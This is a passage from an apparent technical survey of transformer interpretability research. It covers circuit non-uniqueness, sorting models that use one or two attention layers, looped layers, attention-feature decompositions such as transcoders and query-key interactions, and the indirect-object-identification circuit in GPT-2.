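A circuit doesn't have to be unique, either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network without attention to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations each. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the network, and both matched it perfectly. Requiring that a circuit also be necessary would probably rule out some of the 85, but not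 the result for the two algorithms, which already rests on interventions. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, but still more than one.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds circuits with different structures that do the same job in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, different but defensible choices in the analysis led to circuits that were not interchangeable.

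If different circuits always give the same answers, someone who only wants to predict what a model will do has little need to know which one it uses. Tracing a whole circuit can therefore overcome the limits of a single attention map, but tests on new inputs are still needed to distinguish circuits that agree only on familiar ones.

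## Sorting numbers: how trained models use a spare layer

A single attention layer is enough to sort a list of different numbers, so a two-layer model trained on this task has a layer to spare. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained many such models that differed only in their random starting weights. All the successful models sort lists of the training length perfectly, but some need the second attention layer and others work just as well without it. The models that need it can also sort much longer lists, while the others can't.

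### How one layer sorts

The model reads a list and a separator, then writes the numbers in ascending order, as in "8 3 5 | 3 5 8". After writing 3, it has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than 3.

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied a one-layer model with two heads and no MLP, trained on lists of ten numbers from 0 to 50. Each number attended most to numbers slightly larger than itself, and the output-value part copied those numbers. The heads' roles depended on the spacing of numbers in the training lists. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted list were 4.7 apart on average, each head handled its own ranges of numbers. When they were 2.2 apart, one head copied and the other lowered the logits of the numbers it attended to, which made the model more confident overall.

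A head that works this way has trouble separating numbers that are close together. Suppose its score falls by 0.2 for every step above the current number. If the next two numbers in the list are 15 and 30 steps up, the nearer one gets e^3, or about 20 times, as much attention as the other. If they are 1 and 2 steps up, the nearer one gets only 1.2 times as much, and the head copies a mixture of the two.

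Longer lists have smaller gaps between neighboring numbers in sorted order. For K different numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, this is about 15 for a list of 16 numbers and 2 for a list of 128. In a list of all 256 numbers, every gap is 1. Training lists of 16 numbers therefore contain few of the small gaps that are common in long lists.

### Models that use one layer or two

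Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer one head and an MLP and left out position encodings, which would have tied the models to the training length. In most experiments the training lists had 16 numbers. After training, they removed the second attention layer and kept its MLP. Some models still sorted every list correctly, and the rest sorted almost none. Removing the first attention layer made every model fail.

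A model is called single-stage if it works without the second attention layer and two-stage if it doesn't. As with the Clock and the Pizza in modular addition, correct answers on familiar inputs don't show which kind a model is. The split between the two kinds looks especially sharp because a list counts as correct only if every number is right. A model that still got 80% of the numbers right without the second layer would correctly sort only about 3% of 16-number lists (0.8^16), if its errors were independent.

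The attention maps of the two kinds of model differ. In a single-stage model, the current number attends most to the next one but also to several larger numbers. The model can give the right answer even when its largest attention weight is on the wrong number. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the attention layer collects a few candidates, and the MLPs and final readout select one.

This was measured by counting the positions that get more than 4% of a row's attention. At the training length, the count was about 3.6 in single-stage models and 1.5 in each layer of two-stage models. On lists eight times as long, the first layer's count was 8.7 in single-stage models and 3.1 in two-stage models. The count can miss attention that is spread thinly, since at most 24 positions can each have more than 4%.

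At average gap sizes, the second layer of a two-stage model attends to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, and the first layer does so about 86% of the time. Someone who read only the first layer's attention map would underestimate how well the model sorts.

### Small gaps and large gaps

Gatmiry and colleagues propose two reasons why two-stage models cope with long lists. One is that the first layer handles small gaps and the second handles large ones.

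The attention maps give some support for this. As the gap to the next number grows, the first layer attends less to the list and more to the separator, which may act as an attention sink. It also attends more to numbers the model has already written, which can't be the next one. Ablation gives stronger evidence. With the second attention layer removed, most two-stage models still got every number right when the gap was 1 but failed at larger gaps. A minority failed even at a gap of 1, so the layers don't divide the task the same way in every model.

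They then forced attention onto a wrong number and checked whether the model wrote that number. One intervention redirected the first layer's attention, but only along the route that bypasses the second attention layer, and the other redirected the second layer's attention. In 23 two-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers, both interventions could change the answer at a gap of 1, though success rates varied a lot between models. By a gap of 20, redirecting the first layer had almost no effect, while redirecting the second still worked nearly every time.

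Lists of consecutive numbers test the explanation directly, because every gap is 1. Among models trained on lists of 32 numbers from 1 to 256, two-stage models sorted these lists perfectly, although only about one in 10^39 training lists should be consecutive. Single-stage models got 89% of the numbers right, so they would rarely sort a whole list correctly. When trained on lists of 64 numbers, which have many more small gaps, single-stage models also sorted consecutive numbers perfectly.

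However, every model fails abruptly once a gap exceeds a certain size, and this limit shrinks as the training lists get longer. Two-stage models can usually handle larger gaps than single-stage models trained on lists of the same length.

All two-stage models trained on lists of at least 16 numbers could sort lists of up to 256, but results varied for those trained on shorter lists. Among models trained on lists of four numbers, those whose first layer attended more to the list at a gap of 1 did better on long lists (a correlation of 0.77). This fits the division of labour between the two stages, since these models had seen very few small gaps.

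### An upper bound from the first layer

The second proposed mechanism applies mainly at intermediate gaps. The first layer finds a number that is probably a little too high, and the second layer searches below it. Suppose the model has just written 250 and the list also contains 263, 270 and 410. If the first layer attends to 270, the second needs to search only from 250 to 270, where it finds 263. It can ignore 410, and its scores don't need to rank the whole vocabulary correctly.

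Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by choosing which number the first layer attended to and recording where the second layer then attended. With 250 as the current number, the second layer usually attended to a number between 250 and the chosen one. That number rose with the chosen one but levelled off at about 300. When they split the first layer's attention among several numbers, the smallest mostly determined where the second layer attended. This is useful for sorting because the smallest candidate gives the tightest bound.

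The first MLP passes the bound to the second layer. In 13 of the 15 two-stage models tested, the second layer's attention hardly changed when the layer received only that MLP's output. Sorting accuracy fell by at most 0.05 percentage points.

These interventions show that the first layer can steer the second, but they do not show that the bound is what lets the model sort long lists. The pattern did not hold when the chosen number was very close to the current one, which is common in long lists. A better test would keep the second layer, remove only the bound, and measure whether accuracy fell more on long lists than on short ones.

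### What decides which solution a model learns

Small changes in the size of the starting weights can determine whether a model becomes two-stage. With numbers from 1 to 128 and the same scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26% of models became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger weights learns faster, so a first layer that starts with larger weights may solve the task before the second has learned anything useful.

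Models were also more often two-stage when the task was harder. Nearly all were single-stage with numbers up to 64, while most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. Wider models were more often single-stage. With numbers up to 256, every model with 32-dimensional vectors was two-stage, and none with 80-dimensional vectors was. Models thus seem to use the second layer when sorting with one layer would be difficult.

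### When using both layers hurts

The result is reversed on a closely related task, finding the smallest number in a list. Some two-layer models again use only one attention layer and others use both, but the ones that use one layer do better on long lists.

Two-stage models get worse when many numbers are close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage models handle these lists better but have more trouble with repeated numbers, which this task allows. If the minimum has score a₁ and n copies of the next number each have score a₂, the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

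a₁ − a₂ > log n

With 100 copies, the difference has to exceed 4.6. A second layer may help make such fine distinctions, but on this task that matters more when values are close together than when lists are long.

The third task is making change greedily, by always taking the largest coin that fits. With coins of 12, 5 and 1 and a target of 15, the model should write the remainders 3, 2, 1 and 0, although three 5s would use fewer coins. As in sorting, models that depended more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the link was weaker and many models fell between the two kinds. So a simpler solution may generalise better or worse, depending on which inputs each solution gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common.

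### What a one-layer stand-in would miss

Suppose a researcher studied a one-layer model with one head to find out whether two-layer models can sort lists longer than those in training. The one-layer model fails on the longer lists, so the researcher would conclude that two-layer models do too. At equal starting scales, this conclusion would be wrong for 26% of the two-layer models. Removing a two-layer model's second attention layer would show whether the conclusion was right for that model.

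A one-layer model becomes a worse stand-in as layers are added. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 four-layer models with equal starting scales, and none could run on the first attention layer alone. Some needed the first two, some the first three and some all four. When they halved the starting scale of the later layers, 14 of the 50 became single-stage, and again only these failed on long lists. In a brief look at the others, they found no clean division by gap size, and the set of candidates didn't shrink from layer to layer. Even a two-layer model may therefore be a poor guide to how a four-layer one sorts.

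With two heads per layer and 64-dimensional vectors, every two-layer model was single-stage, yet all of them could sort long lists. One-layer models with two heads could too, so the failure on long lists is specific to models with one layer and one head.

The upper-bound mechanism can't explain how a one-layer model sorts, because there is no earlier layer to supply a bound. The two heads may divide the numbers between them, as in the model that Urdshals and Urdshals studied, but the ablations show only that the model needs both.

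A one-layer model can thus behave like a deeper one, even on new inputs, while working differently. This matters for the composition task, where Ramesh and colleagues read the attention map of a one-layer model instead of a 12-layer one. Removing attention layers from the 12-layer model would show whether it depends on only one of them, but even if it does, that layer might work differently from the one in the one-layer model.

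### Stretching a computation over more layers

Extra layers can divide the same computation into smaller steps rather than introduce a new method. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, found signs of this in transformers trained on two artificial languages. The languages have different words but share their abstract grammar, and the best way to predict the next word takes seven steps in sequence. The steps work up from words to abstract categories and then back down.

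As expected, a model's internal vectors for a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers. When Doshi and colleagues trained models with different numbers of layers, the similarity curve kept its shape and stretched to fit the model's depth. A model still needs a minimum depth to carry out the computation. The curve is a coarse measure and doesn't show that each step of the computation stretches in the same way.

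Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared two separately trained language models, the 1.5 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They trained linear maps to predict the vectors at each layer of the larger model from those at each layer of the smaller one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model is a stretched version of the smaller one. But part of this match would appear anyway, because the first layers of both models are close to the same input and the last layers are close to similar predictions.

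Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that language models used more layers for questions with more steps. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues partly disagree in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). They asked models to work out how two people are related from a chain of family relationships. Some larger models reached plausible answers in earlier layers when the chain was short, and most models used more layers to combine information when the chain was long.

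Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. Models with all their weights retrained used the most depth but lost accuracy on chains longer than those in training, while models with only limited changes to their attention weights kept their accuracy. The researchers suggest that the fully retrained models had no spare layers for longer chains. As in finding a minimum, models that used more layers generalised worse.

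### Repeating one layer

If later layers mostly repeat the work of earlier ones, one layer used several times might replace them. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) tested this on tabular data, where a model sees labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of new rows. They trained three versions of a small model called nanoTabPFN: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that passes its vectors through a single layer up to six times.

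The ordinary one-layer model did clearly worse than the other two. The looped model has about 20% as many parameters as the six-layer model but performed almost the same. These tasks therefore require several rounds of computation, but each round can use the same weights. The comparison covers average performance on two collections of mostly small datasets, so the models may still differ on particular tables.

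Models can perform equally well while spreading out their computation differently. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained models to follow links, given in shuffled order, around a cycle of 16 nodes and output the node where they ended up. They compared a block of four layers repeated eight times with an ordinary stack of 32 layers. The looped model solved the task in all five of its training runs and the ordinary model in none of its five. At a lower learning rate, the ordinary model succeeded in four.

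The successful models differed in when probes could read each step of a walk. On four-step walks, the nodes became readable in the looped model one after another, a few layers apart. In the ordinary model, probes could read nothing beyond the starting node for the first 25 layers, and then all four steps became readable between layers 26 and 30. The ordinary model may still have stored earlier progress in a form that a linear probe can't read.

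Activation patching confirmed that the looped model uses the nodes the probes found. When Sesodia and colleagues swapped the model's state partway through a walk for the state from a walk that started elsewhere, the model completed the other walk. The swap worked every time when made after the second pass in two of the three models tested, and after the sixth pass in the third.

Sharing weights across passes doesn't guarantee that each pass makes equal progress either. Looped models with fewer passes than steps took several steps in one pass. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) similarly reports that in a model trained to walk eight steps in six passes, some passes advanced quickly and others slowly.

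A looped single layer has only one set of weights to study. But it lacks the main advantage of a one-layer model for reading attention maps, because each position holds a mixture of tokens from the second pass on.

The maps may settle down with repetition. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined four language models that repeat a block of layers, and found that each layer's map was most similar to its own map in other passes. In three of the models, the vectors soon stopped changing from one pass to the next, so each layer applied the same weights to the same vectors and produced the same map. In the fourth, Ouro, the vectors kept changing, and the maps were similar over the first eight passes but not later.

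## An 18-layer language model: splitting attention into features

From the second layer on, every position in a deep model holds a mixture of information, and a single head may do several unrelated jobs. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, have tried to split both the vectors at these positions and the heads into smaller parts that people can recognise. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report on this work with an 18-layer language model. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

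### Features, autoencoders and transcoders

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents something recognisable, such as "this is the name of an aunt or uncle". Models appear to represent far more features than their activations have dimensions, which can work if the directions overlap only slightly and few features are active at once. This arrangement, known as superposition, probably explains why many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

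A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the features. It converts a vector x into a long list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most strengths to zero, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training rewards both an accurate copy of x and few active features. These goals conflict, so comparing two autoencoders fairly means counting their active features at the same error. Researchers usually work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages where it is strongest.

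A transcoder has the same structure but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can take the place of an MLP. Researchers use transcoders to trace how features in one layer produce features in later ones. When tracing, they hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on the text in question, so, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the explanation leaves out how the model computes those patterns. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are really the model's own neurons. It also finds that replacing MLPs with transcoders changes the model's predictions more than replacing them with sparsified neurons does.

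### Moving features with several heads

Jermyn and colleagues extended the transcoder to attention. Their multi-token transcoder works in three steps:

1. At each source position, an encoder turns the residual stream into feature strengths, as in a sparse autoencoder.
2. Each feature has a fixed list of numbers, its head loadings, with one number for every head in the layer. The transcoder multiplies each head's attention pattern by its loading and adds up the results. This gives the feature a pattern of its own, which moves its strength from the source to other positions.
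3. At each destination, a decoder turns the strengths that arrive into a prediction of the attention layer's output.

If cₙ(h) is the loading of feature n on head h, the strength that arrives at position i is

Σⱼ Σₕ cₙ(h) · Aₕ(i, j) · zₙ(j)

Loadings can be negative, because one head may cancel what another writes. For example, two heads at a verb might divide their attention between the verb's subject and the word just before the verb, and a feature might have loadings of 1.6 and −1 on those heads.

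| | Subject | Word before the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.6 × head 1 − head 2 | 0.6 | 0 |

The feature moves information only from the subject, although neither head's map would suggest this.

The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features and found many that were easy to interpret. One attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features had nearly identical loadings.

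### Whether behaviours span several heads

Attention superposition means that one attention behaviour is spread across several heads, each of which also serves other behaviours. To test for this, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version of the transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features as the original, and its features more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. Some disadvantage was to be expected, since a feature that can combine heads can also use just one. Jermyn and colleagues took the result as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

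They also tested whether attention features extend across layers, using layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of all heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

This shows that the heads in the two layers handle much of the same information, but it doesn't show that they work together. Both layers may read the same feature from the residual stream and use it differently. If every feature appeared in both layers, a joint dictionary would need half as many active features even if the heads did unrelated things with them.

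He, Wang and colleagues provide independent evidence in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). They trained replacements for the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 in each layer, and only 64 are active at any position. Each small head writes in a single direction and learns its attention pattern from scratch. About a quarter of the small heads matched a combination of several original heads. One of them, which continues repeated phrases with the word "you", drew almost equally on two original heads in the same layer.

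If a behaviour spans several heads, a map of one head shows only part of it, mixed with parts of other behaviours. Six heads that each give a token a weight of 0.1 can together move as much information from it as one head that gives it 0.6, even though 0.1 looks negligible on any one map. A bright cell can also mislead if another head cancels its effect, as happens in the model that adds modulo 113.

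Some of the same Anthropic researchers have since become more cautious. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still suspect that some attention features span several heads, but say they have no confirmed example in a real large language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and clear only when several heads are viewed together. The "you" example doesn't meet this standard, because each of the original heads is recognisable as an induction head on its own.

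Luger and colleagues also note that a head can do several jobs without any superposition. Unlike a neuron, which writes in only one direction, a head can write in many, so later layers can tell its behaviours apart. They found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three such behaviours. It helps measure the width of a line by attending from one newline to an earlier one, and it also links the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". When they varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Its attention maps had not revealed this limit, so a single head's map can mislead even when each behaviour belongs to one head.

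### Writing a score as pairs of features

The multi-token transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain them. In some tasks, this leaves out the most important step. To answer a multiple-choice question, for example, the model has to attend to the right option, and the transcoder can't explain how the model selects it.

If the vectors at the query and key positions are sums of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

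s(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b zₐ(i) · z_b(j) · G(a, b) + terms for biases and errors

Here G(a, b) = fₐᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K f_b / √d, where fₐ and f_b are the directions of features a and b. G depends only on the weights and measures how well the head matches feature a in a query with feature b in a key.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model continues with "Sue". Two pairs of features raise the score of "Sue", while the cross terms contribute little. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

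| Query feature at the last "Mary" | Key feature at "Sue" | Strengths | G | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | Comes after "Mary" | 2 and 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| "Mary" | Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Comes after "Mary" | 1 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The score for "Sue" is 6.5. If another token scores 4, "Sue" gets e^2.5 (about 12) times as much attention. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key lowers the score for "Sue" to 4.1, and the two tokens then get almost the same attention. If the other token scored 0, removing the feature would hardly matter, because "Sue" would still get about 60 times as much attention.

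Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested whether scores of this kind predict what a model does. They computed the scores from the weights of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, without running any text, and picked features that should strongly steer the next layer's attention. They then set these features to zero on the texts where they were strongest. Attention typically changed at least 43 times as much as for comparable features when the features mattered in queries, and 9 to 37 times as much when they mattered in keys.

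The full sum is unwieldy. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 pairs. Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid this with query-key diagonalisation, which learns new features that come in matched pairs. Each query feature interacts with only one key feature, so the score becomes

s(i, j) ≈ Σₙ qₙ(i) · kₙ(j)

where qₙ and kₙ are the strengths of the nth query feature and the nth key feature. Training adjusts the features until the softmax of these scores resembles the head's real attention pattern.

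This worked only partly, because the reconstructed patterns were not accurate enough with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features of any kind didn't improve it. The induction features were interpretable and often matched something more abstract than identical tokens, such as surnames or syllables in words that start with C or K.

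Jermyn and colleagues suspect that matching one number with one number is too simple, and they moved on to features with several dimensions each. A similar problem appeared when He and colleagues gave their small heads shorter queries and keys, which made the replacement layers much less accurate.

### How a model checks the colour of a banana

Kamath and colleagues took a more direct approach. They used features from ordinary sparse autoencoders, computed all the pairs and listed the largest. They also calculated how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature at one position and a feature in the next layer at another:

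contribution of head h = z_s · z_t · (f_tᵀ W_O W_V f_s) · Aₕ(i, j)

The subscripts s and t mark the source and target features. Together, the two calculations show which heads carry a connection and why they attend where they do.

In one example, the researchers ask Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", or "No" if the question says "red" instead. Two sets of heads compare the colour in the question with the banana directly. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare the two colours, but they found no clear evidence of this.

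In the first set, called concordance heads, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score and "red" and "banana" lowers it. The discordance heads reverse these effects. When they attend from the colour to "banana", concordance heads write a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes", and discordance heads write a feature for statements that don't fit, which leads to "No". Both attention maps have a bright cell linking a colour to "banana", so a reader couldn't tell from that cell whether the model accepts or rejects the statement.

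To test this account, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Amplifying the output of just one head could also change the answer. The same heads seem to check sums. In "18+5=23", they match the 5 with a feature for numbers that are five apart, again without any clear sign that the model first computes the answer.

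The intervention makes this one of the better-tested explanations of attention in a large model, though it covers only a few prompts. The method explains scores one pair of positions at a time, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter. The autoencoders' errors are also a problem. In a question about the year the Second World War ended, they hid part of how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

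Even so, features can explain attention that makes no sense from the tokens alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that, at "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", gave 0.87 of its attention to an unrelated "a". The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had copied the Zambian feature to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head seems to detect places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell to 0.08. However, when they used 51 other African countries instead, the median was only 0.27, so a mismatch between countries doesn't fully explain the original 0.87.

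### Finding the directions inside a head

Two methods from 2026 look for the important directions in queries and keys without training an autoencoder. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher chooses. They pair each query with a key that matches it in this property and with another that doesn't, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compute

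ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

Everything the two sets share cancels out. A standard matrix decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions the head uses for the property and how many there are.

They first tested the method on single attention heads trained to retrieve an item by two known properties. The method found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties. Swapping the corresponding parts of two keys moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the head had too few dimensions, the properties shared directions and the method gave the wrong count.

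They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the box that holds, say, the jam. In Llama, the heads they studied used two or three directions for the object's place in the list and nine or ten for its identity. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention to another box, but some of each score remained unexplained. The method can find only properties that someone has thought to look for.

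Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, don't need to choose a property. They apply singular value decomposition to a head's query-key part, which splits the score into separate terms:

x(i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x(j) = Σₖ (x(i)·uₖ) · σₖ · (vₖ·x(j))

Each term compares one direction uₖ in the query with one direction vₖ in the key, weighted by σₖ. In a toy model with known features, these directions lined up with the features that the head had to match. This alignment provably occurs under certain conditions, for example when the head has to match only one pair of features and the features are spread evenly in all directions.

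In real models, the features aren't known, so the evidence is indirect. If the directions match features, a few terms should account for most of a head's preference for a token. Franco and colleagues checked this in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M on sentences where John gives something to Mary and the model has to predict "Mary". In the Pythia heads they examined, one to four terms were typically enough.

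That count may be too low, because it stops once the largest terms reach the total, and negative terms can shrink that total. But a few terms also dominated in Pythia under a separate measure that ignores signs, and this effect disappeared when the researchers rotated the directions at random. The largest contributions often came from directions with small σₖ, so someone who kept only a head's strongest directions could miss ones the head uses. Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem when they simplified models that match brackets.

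A head may need only a few directions for one sentence but many to cover everything it does across ordinary text, so these small counts are consistent with the failure of query-key diagonalisation.

### Many heads for one connection

Even a good explanation of each head may not produce a simple circuit. Gao and colleagues object that the head contributions computed by Kamath and colleagues usually involve too many heads, and they attribute this to superposition across heads. In one experiment, for example, Kamath and colleagues had to change the inputs to roughly 3–10% of all heads to stop the model from repeating the name "Sally" after "Aunt".

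This is partly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. So superposition may not be the only cause, but the circuit is still large. The two methods from 2026 don't address this, since both analyse one head at a time.

The small heads of He and colleagues can combine the work of several original heads. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, their team has since combined these heads with transcoders to trace circuits in Qwen3-1.7B. But each small head's attention pattern still comes from long query and key vectors that it shares with a group of other small heads, so it remains hard to explain why the head attends where it does. Luger and colleagues add that restricting each unit to writing in one direction can split a single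 behaviour, such as copying a repeated word, into many features.

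## GPT-2 and OLMo: retraining for sparse attention

One of the best-studied behaviours of language models is indirect object identification, such as finishing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers needed 26 attention heads to explain how the smallest GPT-2 does this, while a model trained only on this task needs just two. Retraining GPT-2 so that its heads attend to far fewer tokens also gives much smaller circuits, but they may not be the circuits of the original model.

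### How GPT-2 finds the name

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, searched for the relevant heads with path patching. This method takes a head's output from a run on a sentence with three unrelated names and inserts it only where it feeds a chosen later component. Working backwards from the model's output, they arrived at this account:

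1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to the token after it. Both kinds record where the first "John" was.
2. At the last position, four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this record. It enters the queries of later heads and steers them away from "John".
3. Three "name-mover" heads at the last position attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it.

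The maps of the S-inhibition heads are easy to misread. These heads attend to the second "John", so they seem to pass on the name, but what they pass on is mostly the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by inserting these heads' outputs from altered sentences, and found that

logit of "Mary" − logit of "John" ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. The name signal t is 1 if correct, 0 if random and −1 if reversed. Reversing only the position signal should give −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model preferred "John" in that case.

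The circuit alone kept 87% of the original 3.56 difference between the two logits. It also suggested a way to cause errors. If GPT-2 avoids predicting whichever name has appeared twice, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should make it wrong more often. With that sentence added, GPT-2 ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

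The account has gaps, however. If a circuit is complete, removing some of its heads should have the same effect as removing them from the full model. Wang and colleagues searched for the worst exceptions and found sets of heads for which the two results differed by up to 3.09. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model fails without the ones after the first layer. The circuit explains only the choice between two names, where GPT-2 prefers the right one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2's accuracy at about 80%, presumably because "Mary" must then score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

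### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads, the difference between the logits fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name. The researchers called these heads backup name movers. Two more heads, which normally lower the logit of the name they attend to, now lowered it less.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains both changes through attention. Once the name movers have written "Mary", the backup heads attend to it less and the negative heads attend to it more. Removing the name movers reverses these effects, so the backup heads copy "Mary" and the negative heads suppress it less.

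Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The backup also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that the model partly compensates for the loss of many heads in its later layers. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does little in the intact model.

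### The same task in one or two layers

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained small models without MLPs on a symbolic version of the task. Each input contains three names, such as "Mary John John", between two markers, and the model must output the name that occurs only once. With six names, there are just 60 possible inputs.

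A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it got every input right. Adhikari's explanation is that the first head writes roughly the sum of the two names and the second writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one. The wrong name cancels:

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

According to Adhikari, the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two differs from it, but one layer can't do this on every input. As in the indexing task, the query always comes from the same end marker, so the third name can't change the ratio between the weights on the first two. If the head gives more weight to "Mary" than to "John" in "Mary John John", it must also do so in "Mary John Mary", where the answer is "John".

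Averaging over inputs could produce the reported pattern. Suppose the exponential of the score is 100 for "Mary" and 1 for "John" in the first two places, and ten times as large in the third. Leaving out the markers, the weights are:

| Input | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary John John | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| John Mary Mary | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

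This head just attends to "Mary" wherever the name appears, but in the average it seems to compare the third name with the one that differs from it.

A two-layer model with one head per layer also solved the task, but its second layer relied on the first layer's output. When Adhikari removed that output from the second layer's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%. Removing it from the values reduced accuracy by 93%, and removing it from the keys reduced accuracy by 27%. This is closer to how GPT-2 works, where earlier heads steer the name movers by changing their queries.

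The small models' task lacks most of what makes the task hard for GPT-2. Wang and colleagues used 100 names and 15 sentence templates, while Adhikari's names always occupy the same three positions. The small models also saw all 60 inputs in training, so their perfect scores don't show that they would handle new ones. They were trained only on this task, so studying them can't show how a circuit shares its heads with other tasks.

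### A gate on every edge

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a trained language model and continue training it until most of its attention is gone. For each pair of positions, every head gets a gate that opens with probability σ(q(i)·k(j)). The head's output before the final matrix becomes

r(i) = Σⱼ g(i, j) A(i, j) v(j)

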